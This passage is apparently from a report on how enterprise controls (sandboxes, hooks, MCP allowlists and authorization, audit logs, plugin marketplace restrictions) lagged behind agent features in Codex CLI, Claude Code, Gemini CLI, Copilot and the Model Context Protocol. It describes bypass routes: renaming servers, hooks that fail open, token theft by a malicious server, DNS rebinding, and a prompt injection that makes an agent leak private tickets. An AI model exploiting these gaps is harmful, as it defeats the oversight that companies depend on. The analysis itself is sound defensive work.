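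Codex's sandbox also can't restrict remote MCP servers, because their tools act on other computers, so OpenAI relies on approval prompts for them. Codex always prompts the user before calling a tool labelled destructive, but this helps only if the server's developer has labelled the tool honestly.

A vendor can ship this kind of sandbox at launch because Apple and the Linux developers built the necessary mechanisms into their operating systems years earlier. The client only has to choose the rules and run each command under them, and the sandbox works the same way for a hobbyist as for a bank.

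Suppose instead that a company wants to forbid Full Auto for all its staff. It needs accounts so that the client can identify them, administrators with the authority to write the rule, and a server to store and deliver it. In *Codex CLI Enterprise Managed Configuration*, Vaughan (2026), who runs a website about Codex, describes all three: administrators write a policy, a member signs in to the company's workspace, and Codex fetches the policy from OpenAI before the first turn. A company can use its own device management instead of OpenAI's server, but then the rule covers only the machines it manages.

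### What OpenAI added for organisations

These lags are measured from the launch of Codex CLI. An outside copy of the repository, stored with a change by Eternal (2026), has files dated the same day.

| Control | Version or date | Days after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Codex usage logs | 11 December 2025 | 239 |
| Enforced settings | By January 2026 | At most 290 |
| First hooks, experimental | 0.114.0, March 2026 | At least 328 |
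| Hooks that can block a shell command | By 0.117.0, 30 March 2026 | 328 to 348 |
| Telemetry export | By 12 April 2026 | At most 361 |
| Stable hooks that administrators can enforce | 0.124.0, 23 April 2026 | 372 |
| MCP allowlist | By 27 April 2026 | At most 376 |
| Settings fetched from OpenAI's server | By 11 May 2026 | At most 390 |

Rows marked "at most" give the latest possible date, and some of those controls may be months older. The MCP allowlist almost certainly is. GitHub numbers a repository's issues and proposed changes in the order they are opened, and the allowlist proposal has a lower number than one opened on 2 March.

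#### Enforced settings

OpenAI distinguishes "requirements", which users can't override, from "managed defaults", which they can change during a session. An administrator writes the requirements in a file called `requirements.toml`:

```toml
allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]
allowed_approval_policies = ["untrusted", "on-request"]
```

The first line leaves out the mode that runs commands without a sandbox, and the second leaves out the policy of never asking for approval. If a developer's configuration conflicts with these lines, Codex uses a permitted value and notifies the developer.

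This file let admins enforce the sandbox, which had previously been a user's choice. OpenAI had documented the file for the terminal client and editor extensions by January 2026. Claude Code's sandbox came 187 days after Codex CLI's launch, but ten days later, on 30 October 2025, Anthropic let organisations block the main way around it. OpenAI shipped a sandbox first, but its customers may not have been the first who could enforce one.

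#### MCP servers and networks

Codex's allowlist for MCP servers was stricter in its first version than GitHub's. *Restrict MCP servers from requirements.toml*, by gt-oai, explains that the client checks both a server's name and its address or local path. A developer therefore can't get a forbidden server through by renaming it, which was possible with GitHub's.

A developer can still replace the program at an approved path with another one. gt-oai considered approving only an exact copy of each program, identified by a hash (a short code computed from a file's contents). That would have blocked every update until an administrator approved it, and gt-oai left the problem out of scope.

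Administrators can list permitted and forbidden domains for network access. viyatb-oai's *fix* describes these lists as a starting point that users can add to by default. A company that wants a closed list has to set `managed_allowed_domains_only = true`. An administrator could easily miss that setting and assume that users can't add domains.

OpenAI applies these rules to its own staff. The configuration in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* blocks pastebin.com, a site where anyone can post text, and limits web search to stored copies of pages. The settings were then under `experimental_network`. By 5 November 2026, according to Releasebot, some of OpenAI's technical documentation covered managed network limits under `permissions.network`, so OpenAI may be dropping the experimental label.

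#### Repairs to the sandbox

Containment that ships early can still break later. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI released version 0.170.0, which fixed a bug where permission updates and "child threads" (separate conversations that an agent starts for parts of a task) lost existing sandbox restrictions. Five days earlier, it had changed `codex exec`, the command for running Codex unattended, to ignore a project's own configuration and MCP servers in any folder the user has not marked as trusted, even if the user has given the agent permission to write there. The release notes don't give a start date for either problem.

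### Which log covers a developer's laptop?

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI added logs of Codex usage to its Compliance Logs Platform, which supplies records as files that nobody can alter. OpenAI's *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* says events appear within minutes. It is unclear which Codex usage the logs cover.

OpenAI says that in its own set-up, signing in through the company's workspace makes Codex activity available in these logs. PromptArmor, a security vendor, says in its guide *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* that the Compliance API does not cover Codex on a user's computer, and quotes OpenAI: "Usage in local environments is not available." Local use includes the desktop app, the terminal client and the editor extension.

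Both could be right if they describe different dates or different records. The usage logs might show who ran Codex and when, while the API leaves out the text of local conversations. Datadog's *OpenAI Codex* supports this kind of reading, since its integration collects the user's identity, tool activity and estimated cost for each turn. A company would still have to test whether an investigator could read the command that deleted a folder, as with Claude Code's session records.

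Telemetry can fill part of the gap. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Governance APIs* (2026) describes two separate streams from the client, anonymous usage figures that go to OpenAI and an optional OpenTelemetry export that goes to the customer's own collector. PromptArmor points out that administrators turned on the export through managed defaults, so a user could turn it off during a session. PromptArmor suggests enforcing a hook that keeps the record instead, which customers could not do until April 2026.

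### The request for hooks in Gemini CLI

A Gemini CLI user asked for hooks in *Feature Request: Implement a Hooks System for Custom Automation and Workflow Integration*. The request is undated, but it describes Claude Code's hooks as recently introduced, so the user wrote it after 30 June 2025.

Like the programmers who welcomed Claude Code's hooks, the user complained that a model can forget written instructions, such as one to format every file after editing it. Hooks would put these steps in configuration that always runs, instead of in the prompt. The user also wanted hooks to stop edits to sensitive files, block `rm -rf` and log every shell command to a secure audit file. The user called protecting files and commands "a critical feature for enterprise adoption".

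*Comprehensive Hooking System*, a detailed design by Edilmo in Google's tracker, copies the input format and exit codes of Claude Code's hooks so that customers can reuse their scripts. It also adds events that run before a request reaches the model. The maintainers' response is visible mainly in two labels. With one, they marked the work as important but suitable for a future release. With the other, they reserved it for Google's own team, so an outside programmer who wanted hooks sooner could not take it on.

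Google's *Tailor Gemini CLI to your workflow with hooks* announced that hooks were on by default from version 0.26.0, released in late January 2026. The user waited about seven months at most. The wait may have been shorter, because the wording suggests that people could turn hooks on themselves in earlier versions. The finished hooks do most of what the user requested. Gemini CLI waits for them to complete before continuing, and they can block or record an action.

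But the request covered only hooks in a user's or project's settings, both of which a developer can edit. Edilmo's design added a system level, but project settings could override it. That order suits a team that wants to adapt a general rule to one project, but a company trying to enforce a rule on every project needs system settings to override project settings.

Google gave Gemini CLI at least one governance control well before it added hooks. Within the tool's first few months, administrators could create a system-wide settings file that overrode users' and projects' settings, and could list the permitted MCP servers in it. The list matched servers only by name, so users could get around it by renaming a server, a workaround that OpenAI's allowlist prevents.

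### How Codex got its hooks

OpenAI's hooks began with *start of hooks engine* (eternal-openai, 2026), a change that one of its engineers proposed on 2 March 2026 and OpenAI merged eight days later. It offered hooks for two events, the start of a session and the end of a turn, and neither could stop a shell command.

In the review, a colleague noticed that hooks run outside the sandbox. A hook at the end of a turn receives the model's last message, so a carelessly written script could execute text the model produced. The colleague called this "a bit dangerous". eternal-openai agreed that hooks are inherently unsafe but did not think OpenAI should have to secure them. This is fair, since the customer writes the script, but it means that adding a control can create a way around the sandbox that was there first.

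The reviewers did get a different fault fixed. The first draft ignored malformed hook responses, and the final version reported them as errors.

*Codex CLI Hooks Engine* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a hook that, by 30 March, could block shell commands. It was off by default, did not work on Windows and did not cover any other tool. A company could use it to stop the agent from overwriting a production file with a shell command, but the agent could still make the same change with its own editing tool.

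A user reported the missing file edits on 3 April. According to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Hooks Graduate to Stable*, this was the most requested improvement to hooks, and OpenAI delivered it 20 days later in version 0.124.0, along with hooks for MCP tools. That release also marked hooks as stable and let administrators enforce them. (Vaughan's later *Codex CLI Hooks After GA* puts general availability on 14 May, three weeks after the stable label.)

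User demand probably helped get controls added. OpenAI ranks feature requests by votes and closes those with too few, according to *Codex features are prioritized by votes in GitHub issues tab*. Some of the demand was for convenience. On 17 April, Abhinav answered two requests with a hook that runs when Codex is about to ask for approval (*Add PermissionRequest hooks support*). One user wanted a sound to play at that moment, and the other wanted a script to approve or refuse on the user's behalf.

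### What Codex hooks miss

As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Hooks* called the blocking hook "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary". Codex could often do blocked work through another tool. The hook did not intercept web searches and missed some shell commands run through `unified_exec`, a newer mechanism, so even a perfect script enforced by an administrator would not have checked every command.

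Codex hooks also fail open if they crash, time out or return invalid output (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Hooks*). A company that moves its scripts from Claude Code could therefore lose an approval step. In Claude Code, a hook that returns "ask" makes the agent get the user's approval. In May, Codex did not support that response, so it reported an error and ran the command.

OpenAI was stricter about hooks from elsewhere. Codex skips a new or changed hook until the user reviews it, which protects developers who download a project containing a malicious hook. Hooks that an administrator enforces don't need this review, and users can't disable them. However, Codex doesn't deliver the scripts these hooks run, so the company has to install them on each machine separately.

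Later releases added more points at which a hook can run. Version 0.148.0, released on 17 August 2026, introduced background hooks. Vaughan (2026), in *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0*, recommends them for logging because the agent doesn't wait for them. For the same reason, they can't block anything. Two releases at the end of August added hooks for interrupted turns and for the results of MCP tools. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.150.0 & v0.151.0*, concludes that customers can now intercept every meaningful phase of a turn. That doesn't mean hooks cover every tool, and most of the gaps OpenAI listed in May were in tool coverage.

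The release notes from late October to 18 November don't list an option to make Codex hooks fail closed, like the one Anthropic added that month. OpenAI may have added one earlier in the autumn.

### Early and late in the same product

Set beside Claude Code, Codex CLI is far ahead on one control and far behind on another:

| Control | Codex CLI, days from launch | Claude Code, days from preview |
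|---|---|---|
| Command sandbox on Macs | 0 | At least 234 |
| Hook that can block a shell command | 328 to 348 | At least 122 |
| Settings an organisation can enforce | At most 290 | At most 177 |

Anthropic shipped a sandbox later than OpenAI, and OpenAI shipped hooks later than Anthropic, so which company looks slower depends on the control being compared. The controls also don't replace one another. A developer working alone gets most of the benefit of a sandbox but has little use for enforced settings, while a sandbox that any employee can turn off may not satisfy a bank's rules.

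Starting with containment helps because an agent's worst mistakes on a laptop, such as deleting files outside the project, can happen on the first day. A sandbox limits them even for users who don't know it exists. A company that needs enforcement can wait to adopt the tool, provided it knows enforcement is missing and can keep its staff from installing the tool anyway.

Existing controls can also cover new capabilities from launch. In June 2026, OpenAI added Record & Replay to the Codex app, which records a person carrying out a task on a Mac and turns it into reusable instructions for the agent. According to OpenAI's *Codex changelog* (2026), the user or their administrator must first enable Computer Use, the existing feature that lets the agent operate other programs. A company that had kept Computer Use off therefore did not need a new control to block Record & Replay.

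## The Model Context Protocol: tool access first, authorization four months later

Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Codex each have an allowlist that limits which MCP servers an agent can use. An allowlist doesn't identify the agent's user to the server, so the protocol has to provide a way to do that. Anthropic announced MCP on 25 November 2024, but the specification didn't include a standard way for clients to log in until 26 March 2025, 121 days later. Most early servers ran on the user's own computer, where a login would have added little. But the first version also allowed servers on a network, and Claude Code didn't support the new login until June.

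### How a client finds and calls a tool

Suppose a company's ticket system has an MCP server, and a developer adds it to an agent's configuration. The client and the server then go through these steps:

1. The client starts the server on the developer's machine or connects to it over the network.
2. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a definition of each tool.
3. The client gives the definitions to the model along with the developer's prompt.
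4. The model picks a tool and writes the inputs for it.
5. The client sends a `tools/call` request. The server runs the tool and returns the result, which the client passes to the model.

A definition for a search tool could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "search_tickets",
  "description": "Find tickets that contain a phrase",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "query": { "type": "string" } },
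    "required": ["query"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
}
```

To use it, the client sends the tool's name and a value for `query`. Nothing in the definition identifies the user.

For a local server, that is usually fine. An early Model Context Protocol specification describes a transport called stdio, in which the client launches the server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it through the server's standard input and output. Other computers can't join that exchange. If the server needs a password for the ticket system, it can read one from settings on the developer's machine. Under the protocol's authorization rules, stdio servers should still do this instead of using the login framework.

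A remote server has a web address that other people may be able to reach, so it has to check who is calling and which tickets that person may see.

A login wouldn't stop a malicious local server, because local servers normally run with the developer's own permissions and can already read the developer's files. It is more useful for the client to ask the developer before installing or running the server. Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) lists explicit consent for this among the changes of 25 November 2025, exactly a year after the protocol was announced. Individual clients may have asked sooner.

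### Was the first version only for local use?

There is good evidence that Anthropic had local servers in mind. AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2* reports that users at first downloaded servers and ran them on their own machines. The Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that now hosts MCP, describes the original design as one application, such as Claude's desktop app, talking to a local process. The early specification also said clients should support stdio whenever possible.

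The first version, Model Context Protocol (2024), already had a network transport, in which the server ran as an independent process that could handle connections from several clients. The specification made "proper authentication for all connections" a "SHOULD", which in standards documents means a strong recommendation, rather than a "MUST", which means a requirement.

A developer could still protect a remote server with their own system of keys. But a client from another company would have no standard way to get a key, and MCP is meant to let any client work with any server. The maintainers seem to have recognised this problem quickly. By 10 December 2024 they were reviewing a proposal to let clients send credentials, such as an API key, when they connected.

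Local use justifies the lack of authorization for most of the servers people ran in those months, but it doesn't explain why the network transport shipped without a standard login. The 121 days fairly measure the lag for remote servers but mean very little for stdio servers.

### One login, step by step

According to the Model Context Protocol changelog for March 2025, the new authorization framework is based on OAuth 2.1. OAuth is the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons. The user approves access through a login service, which gives the client a temporary key, called an access token, to use instead of the user's password.

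Suppose the ticket server is at `https://mcp.example.com` and uses the company's login service. With the later revisions included, a login works roughly like this:

1. The client contacts the server without a token, and the server refuses. The client then looks up which login service the server uses.
2. The client fetches a file from the login service that lists the addresses for signing in and collecting tokens.
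3. The client identifies itself, preferably by giving a web address where its developer has published its details.
4. The client opens the login page in a browser. Its request includes `resource=https%3A%2F%2Fmcp.example.com`, which names the server the token is for. The developer signs in and approves.
5. The login service sends the client a code, which the client exchanges for an access token.
6. The client sends the token with every request. The server checks that the token is valid and was issued for this server, then runs the tool.

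Steps 1 and 4 changed in June 2025. In the March text of Model Context Protocol (2025), the client looked for login details at an address derived from the MCP server's own, and tried default addresses if it found none. On 18 June, the maintainers made the `resource` value in step 4, called a resource indicator, compulsory for clients.

#### The stolen token

The developer might also add a useful-looking server at `https://tools.example.net`, which an attacker runs. The attacker has configured the server to report to the client that it uses the company's login service, so the developer sees the familiar login page and approves.

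Without a resource indicator, the login service might issue a token that works on every server that trusts the service. The client sends this token to the attacker's server, and the attacker can use it to read the company's tickets. With the indicator, the login service marks the token as valid only for the attacker's server, `tools.example.net`. The attacker still receives the token, but the ticket server rejects it.

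This works only if the client sends the indicator, the login service puts it in the token, and the server checks it. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification requires clients to send the indicator even to login services that don't support it. With those services, the login can succeed without binding the token to anything, and the developer sees no difference.

#### The code from the wrong login service

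On 28 July 2026 the maintainers addressed a related attack on step 5. A client that uses many MCP servers also deals with many login services. An attacker who runs one of these services could trick the client into handing over a code that a legitimate service had issued.

Under the July revision, login services should include their name when they return a code. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog requires clients to check the name before using the code, but only if a name is present, so the rule does not protect a login service that omits it. Clients must also store their credentials separately for each login service and may not reuse one service's credentials with another.

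The same revision deprecated the older method for step 3, in which a client registers itself with each login service it encounters. Published client identity documents had been the recommended method since November 2025. The older method will work for at least another twelve months, which gives developers time to switch but keeps two methods in use.

### Letting the organisation decide

Even with all of this, each employee still chooses which servers to connect and could connect a personal account to a work tool. On 4 June 2025, Parecki (2025) proposed moving that choice to the company's identity provider, the service staff use to sign in to work applications, in *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows*.

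When an employee signs in, the client gets a signed statement of identity from the identity provider. The client exchanges the statement for a token from the MCP server's login service, without showing a consent page. An administrator decides in advance which groups and roles may use each server, and the identity provider refuses everyone else. This lets administrators control access, whereas the ordinary login mainly lets users control their own data.

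Okta announced in *Cross App Access extends MCP to bring enterprise-grade security* that the November 2025 update had added this method as an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. The extension became stable in June 2026, between 553 and 582 days after Anthropic announced MCP. InfoQ (2026) reported that it was meant to replace separate consent prompts with a single sign-on.

The Model Context Protocol launch post promises "one auditable trail across every connector". That trail records access decisions, such as whether an employee was allowed to use the ticket server. A company would need another record to find out which tickets the agent read.

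### Written, supported and enforced

The specification defines what developers should build, so its dates don't show when clients and servers adopted a change. Many developers use a software development kit (SDK), a library that handles the protocol's messages, so a change often has to be added to the SDKs before it reaches clients and servers. Even then, a client can support a check without requiring it.

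| Change | Written in the specification | Supported in SDKs | Available in clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth login | 26 March 2025 | Unknown | Claude Code, June 2025 |
| Token bound to one server | 18 June 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Client identity documents | 25 November 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Organisation-level authorization | 25 November 2025, stable June 2026 | Unknown | Claude, Claude Code, Cowork and VS Code, by June 2026 |
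| Check on the login service's name | 28 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 in four main SDKs | Promised for Claude products "soon" after release |

Claude Code has the best-documented date for adding OAuth login. Anthropic added login for remote servers in June 2025, 67 to 96 days after the authorization framework entered the specification and 188 to 217 days after it announced MCP. For Claude Code users, the lag was therefore over six months, rather than the four months it took to add authorization to the specification. Anthropic presumably had a head start on other vendors because it created MCP.

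Claude Code began supporting MCP authorization in June 2025, but this doesn't mean that it enforced authorization. Authorization is optional in MCP, so a client that can log in may also connect to a server that requires no login. It is also unclear from the month alone whether Claude Code bound its tokens, because the revision requiring that came out partway through it, on 18 June.

Newer revisions have also spread slowly. Stack Overflow (2026) said on 21 January, 57 days after the November revision, that the June 2025 version was the more widely implemented of the two.

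Organisation-level authorization depended on even more companies. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* describes Anthropic's version as the first implementation of the extension. At the June launch, Okta was the only supported identity provider, and seven companies, including Atlassian, Figma and Linear, had servers that worked with it. Companies with other identity providers couldn't yet use the standard, even though it was stable.

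By July 2026 the SDKs had caught up. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release post announced that the TypeScript, Python, Go and C# SDKs supported the new version on the day of its release. Clients were still behind. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) said that support would reach its products soon.

#### A requirement that was off by default

The first specification's one firm rule for network servers was that they had to check the `Origin` header, which shows which website a browser's request came from. The check blocks DNS rebinding, an attack in which a malicious website changes where its domain name points, so that a visitor's browser treats a server on the visitor's own machine as part of the site.

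According to a security advisory from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, the TypeScript SDK didn't turn on its protection against this attack by default. Its developers left it off so that existing servers would keep working. Mondoo, a security company, lists the same fault in the Python SDK, which has since changed its default.

The attack worked only on HTTP servers that ran locally without authentication, which the maintainers advised against. Servers using stdio were safe. The attack still weakens the local-use defence a little, because a website could call tools on a server running only on the developer's laptop. The date of a rule in the specification is also little help to a customer, since this rule dated from 2024 and developers who accepted the SDK's defaults didn't follow it.

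### What the protocol leaves to clients

The ticket server can use a token to identify the user an agent is acting for, but not to check whether that user approved this particular search or whether malicious text hidden in a ticket caused the model to make it. MCP leaves approval prompts, allowlists and audit records to the client, which is why they vary so much between products.

The protocol does offer clients some help with approval. The March 2025 revision added tool annotations, short labels in which a server describes its own tools:

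| Annotation | What it tells the client | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems | True |

A client might automatically run tools annotated as read-only and ask before using those annotated as destructive. But a dishonest server can annotate a tool as read-only when it actually deletes tickets. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore requires clients to distrust annotations unless they come from a trusted server.

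In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers recalled that Justin Spahr-Summers, who helped create MCP, had asked during the original review how a client could use an annotation it couldn't trust. The maintainers settled on calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

The defaults are cautious, since a tool without annotations counts as potentially destructive. But many servers omit annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. Most clients treat a server as trusted once someone installs it. According to the maintainers, no client let users filter tools by annotation or showed annotations in its approval prompts. The nearest equivalent in use was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had enabled.

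Accurate annotations have limits too, because the danger often comes from combining tools that may each be harmless alone. If an agent can read private tickets, open web pages written by strangers and send messages, an attacker can put instructions in a web page telling the agent to send out the tickets. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

Five proposals for more annotations were open in March, one written jointly by people from GitHub and OpenAI. Some would let a client detect when a session had all three abilities. None of the five appears in the Model Context Protocol index of accepted and final proposals, which runs to October 2026. The maintainers recommend sandboxes or network controls for anyone who needs a guarantee that data can't leave.

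### Plans for audit and enterprise control

In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol roadmap listed audit trails among the problems companies kept running into. It described enterprise readiness as the least defined of its four priorities, and no working group for it existed. The next roadmap reported that most of the enterprise work delivered by August was on authorization.

MCP now has an Enterprise Interest Group, which is exploring a standard format for records of tool calls. Its recommendations are non-binding, and its charter doesn't let it write or own proposals to change the specification, so it has to pass its findings to other groups.

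The most concrete proposal is for interceptors, small programs that sit between a client and a server. The Model Context Protocol working group's charter describes two types: validators, which inspect a message and pass or refuse it, and mutators, which change it. In the ticket example, a validator could refuse a search result containing a customer's card number, or a mutator could remove the number and let the rest through. The group also plans an audit mode and a sample interceptor for audit logging.

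MCP Hangar's *ADR-005*, a design note from an independent project, dates the original proposal to November 2025 and the working group to April 2026. The Model Context Protocol's list of the group's work still shows the proposal as a draft, with no target date or named lead.

Two smaller changes in the July revision will help companies build their own records and controls:

- Requests to remote servers now carry the tool's name in an HTTP header. A company's gateway, a server through which it routes its traffic, can block or count calls to a tool without reading the whole message.
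- The specification documents how to attach an OpenTelemetry trace identifier to a request, so an investigator can match the client's record of a call with the server's. This proposal dates from 25 April 2025, so it took 459 days to reach a release.

The July revision also deprecated MCP's own Logging feature and pointed developers to OpenTelemetry. The feature carried whatever messages a server was programmed to send and wasn't an audit log, so this was a smaller loss than it might seem. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Growing Up* (2026) welcomes the change, arguing that teams already have monitoring tools.

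On 16 November 2026, 721 days after MCP's announcement, the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap still listed no audit format among its planned deliverables. Its security priority was a standard way to identify agents that work when no user is present to approve a login.

The maintainers expect enterprise features to arrive as optional extensions, because a hobbyist's local server shouldn't have to meet a bank's requirements. That is a reasonable argument for moving slowly. Client vendors can also keep records without a standard, as Anthropic does with the content of MCP calls. The lack of a standard format is mostly a problem for companies that use several agents and have to reconcile a different record from each.

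### Two releases a year

On 11 November 2026 the Model Context Protocol maintainers announced that they would publish the specification on the last Tuesday of March and September. The next version is due on 30 March 2027. A proposal that isn't ready moves to a later release instead of delaying the specification.

Proposals must be final two and a half months before a release, which means mid-January for the March version. A control finished in late January would wait about eight months, until the 28 September release. The new schedule has already delayed the next release, which had been planned for December 2026. Critical security fixes can still be added during the last month before a release if the core maintainers vote for them.

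The same rule applies to new capabilities, so it doesn't favour them over controls. It could still widen the lag if a capability meets the deadline and its control doesn't. Nothing in the announcement requires the two to ship together.

For most changes, though, the schedule may be an improvement. The gaps between revisions had grown from 84 days to 160 and then 245, so a six-month gap would be shorter than the last one. The main SDKs are also due to have test versions six weeks before each release, which should shorten the delay between writing a control into the specification and supporting it in the SDKs. If an SDK is late, the maintainers will document the gap and publish the specification anyway.

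Extensions can ship outside the release schedule. Organisation-level authorization became stable between two releases, and interceptors could too. The same is true of new capabilities, and the maintainers expect to finish an extension for uploading and downloading files before the end of 2026, ahead of the March release. In the draft, the client gets the user's approval before sending a file. If no user is present, the decision depends on "agent policy", which someone other than the protocol's maintainers has to supply.

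## Plugin systems: installation, approved sources and scanning

Under MCP, each client decides which servers may run, and plugins make that decision harder. A plugin is a package that adds several things to an agent at once, often including an MCP server. Developers usually find plugins through a marketplace, a catalogue that a vendor, a company or an individual can publish. GitHub let developers install plugins at least 152 days before companies could restrict where the plugins came from. Anthropic released Cowork's plugin marketplace and its admin controls on the same day.

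### What one installation changes

Suppose a developer wants help publishing the company's website and types `/plugin install example-co/deploy-helper` in Copilot CLI. Copilot fetches the package from that GitHub repository. In the format that GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) describes, it could look like this:

```
deploy-helper/
  plugin.json            the plugin's name and format version
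  skills/                instructions for publishing the site
  mcp.json               the MCP servers to connect
  com.github.copilot/    hooks, commands, rules and custom agents
```

Each part affects the agent differently:

| Part | Effect after installation |
|---|---|
| Skill | The model gets new instructions for a type of task |
| Command | The user gets a new shortcut |
| Custom agent | The user gets a version of the agent with its own instructions and tools |
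| MCP server | The agent gets new tools, and a local server runs as a program on the developer's machine |
| Hook | A program runs automatically at fixed points in the session |

The developer accepts all of this with one decision. A plugin installed for its publishing instructions could also connect the agent to an outside service. In Claude Code, the same plugin could include a hook that returns "allow", which would remove the approval prompt for using that service. A developer who would have refused either change on its own might not notice it in a package.

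Microsoft's *Agent plugins* advises users to check a plugin for skills, agents, hooks and MCP servers before installing it. This is good advice, but an employer can't tell whether users followed it.

Until a February 2026 release, Copilot CLI apparently could leave a plugin's MCP servers running after a developer uninstalled the plugin. The release notes for that version, copied in NewReleases' *npm @github/copilot 0.0.402* (2026), list "Stop MCP servers when uninstalling plugins" as a change.

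GitHub published the Agent Plugins format on 6 August 2026 with AWS, Microsoft, OpenAI, Vercel and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. The format lets one package work in several vendors' agents, but it standardises only skills and MCP servers. Other clients ignore the `com.github.copilot` folder, so if a hook in that folder checks every publishing command, a developer who installs the plugin in another agent gets the MCP server without the check.

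### From open installation to approved sources

GitHub and Microsoft added plugins and controls for companies to Copilot and VS Code in small steps during 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 January | Copilot CLI's release notes mention plugins |
| 3 February | Plugins can include hooks |
| 4 March | VS Code supports plugins |
| 18 March | VS Code updates plugins automatically |
| 6 May | Companies can install plugins centrally in Copilot CLI (preview) |
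| 5 June | Companies can do the same in VS Code (preview) |
| 25 June | Companies can restrict plugin sources in both (preview) |
| 16 November | Companies can block customisations that don't come from a plugin or managed settings |

The January date is the latest possible start for plugins. It comes from NewReleases' *npm @github/copilot 0.0.394* (2026), which mentions a fix to the skills in plugins, so some kind of plugin probably existed already. A slightly later version could install plugins from GitHub repositories, web addresses and local folders, according to NewReleases' *npm @github/copilot 0.0.396*. The VS Code dates come from Microsoft's *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026) and a copy of the Copilot extension's changelog on CoCalc.

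The restriction on sources arrived at least 152 days after plugins reached Copilot CLI, 120 days after the CLI became generally available, and 113 days after plugins reached VS Code. Until June, companies had no way to permit some plugins and refuse the rest, though they could keep the whole CLI off. VS Code users had to turn on a setting before they could use plugins. Microsoft's documentation shows that organisations can manage that setting, but not when this became possible. If it was possible from March, companies could block plugins in VS Code from launch.

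Companies could distribute plugins before they could restrict them. GitHub (2026) presented the May release partly as a governance tool, because an administrator could use a plugin to give everyone an always-on hook. GitHub (2026) repeated the point when VS Code followed. For 50 days, a company could put its own safety hook on every developer's Copilot CLI but had no list to stop those developers from installing plugins from unknown sources.

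GitHub (2026) announced the restriction on 25 June. An administrator now writes settings like these:

```json
{
  "extraKnownMarketplaces": {
    "company-plugins": {
      "source": {
        "source": "github",
        "repo": "example-co/plugins"
      },
      "autoUpdate": false
    }
  },
  "strictKnownMarketplaces": [
    { "source": "github", "repo": "example-co/plugins" }
  ],
  "enabledPlugins": {
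    "deploy-helper@company-plugins": true,
    "web-poster@company-plugins": false
  }
}
```

The first setting only offers developers a marketplace. `strictKnownMarketplaces` permits only the listed marketplaces and also disables those built into Copilot. An empty list blocks every source. The last setting requires one plugin and forbids another, and a project's own configuration can't override either choice.

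In August, GitHub described a team's plugin and marketplace settings as additions to the company's. By late November, it documented a team's list of permitted marketplaces as a replacement for the company's list, where the company allows an override. A team that lists only the one extra marketplace it wants would lose access to all the others. A careless team list could also admit a source that the company had left out.

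GitHub added plugin controls to Copilot one client at a time, as it did with Copilot's other managed settings. GitHub (2026) announced the controls for JetBrains editors at the end of August, about two months after the restriction first appeared.

### Files that never were a plugin

A list of approved marketplaces controls where plugins come from, but developers can also add skills, hooks and MCP servers without a plugin. Someone who couldn't install `deploy-helper` from a forbidden repository could download its files into the right project folders, and Copilot would load them as ordinary customisations.

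On 16 November 2026, 144 days after it introduced the restriction on sources, GitHub added a setting that lets administrators close this route. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*, which summarises GitHub's changelog post, gives the setting's name as `strictPluginOnlyCustomization`. It blocks standalone customisations from users and projects in five categories: skills, custom agents, hooks, MCP servers and executable extensions. Administrators can apply it to all five or only some. It is off by default, and GitHub's reference page for managed settings still didn't list it on 24 November.

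The new setting doesn't limit which plugins people install, so if a company uses only that setting, a developer could put the downloaded files in a plugin and install it from a local folder. The marketplace list blocks that, but on its own it would still let the developer use the files without a plugin. A company that wants to prevent both needs both settings.

KBY Technologies recommends starting with MCP servers and executable extensions, which seems sensible. But it overstates the previous risk when it says that only a developer's own judgment could block a new MCP server. Companies had been able to use GitHub's MCP allowlists since August. GitHub recommends using those lists together with the plugin settings, because an approved plugin may contain an unapproved server.

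The name of the setting may also mislead people who use several agents. brewpirate's *Plugin-related settings keys*, a set of third-party notes on Claude Code, lists a setting with the same name by mid-May 2026, six months before GitHub's. The notes describe it as admitting only plugins on the company's own list, which would be much stricter. They are a weak source and may be wrong, but it would be safer for an administrator to test the line before copying it between products.

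### Anthropic's plugins and Cursor's marketplaces

By 21 August 2025, Anthropic had admin controls for desktop extensions, which are similar to plugins and package MCP servers for Claude's desktop app. It launched plugins for Claude Code on 9 October, in version 2.0.12.

The brewpirate notes show that companies could block chosen marketplaces in Claude Code by mid-May 2026, so this control arrived at most about 218 days after plugins did. The true lag could be far shorter. From the week after plugins launched, companies also had some control over the MCP servers a plugin can contain, through the MCP allowlist.

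Anthropic has since fixed parts of the system. Until 6 November 2026, a folder added to a session could register its own marketplaces before the developer had accepted it as trusted. On 9 November, 396 days after plugins launched, Anthropic stopped people from adding a marketplace under a name their organisation had already assigned to another source. A plugin's identifier, such as `deploy-helper@company-plugins`, contains the marketplace's name but not its address, so if somebody had registered a different repository as `company-plugins`, the wrong code could have satisfied a rule requiring that plugin. Claude Code now hides the other entry and reinstalls the plugins from the organisation's source.

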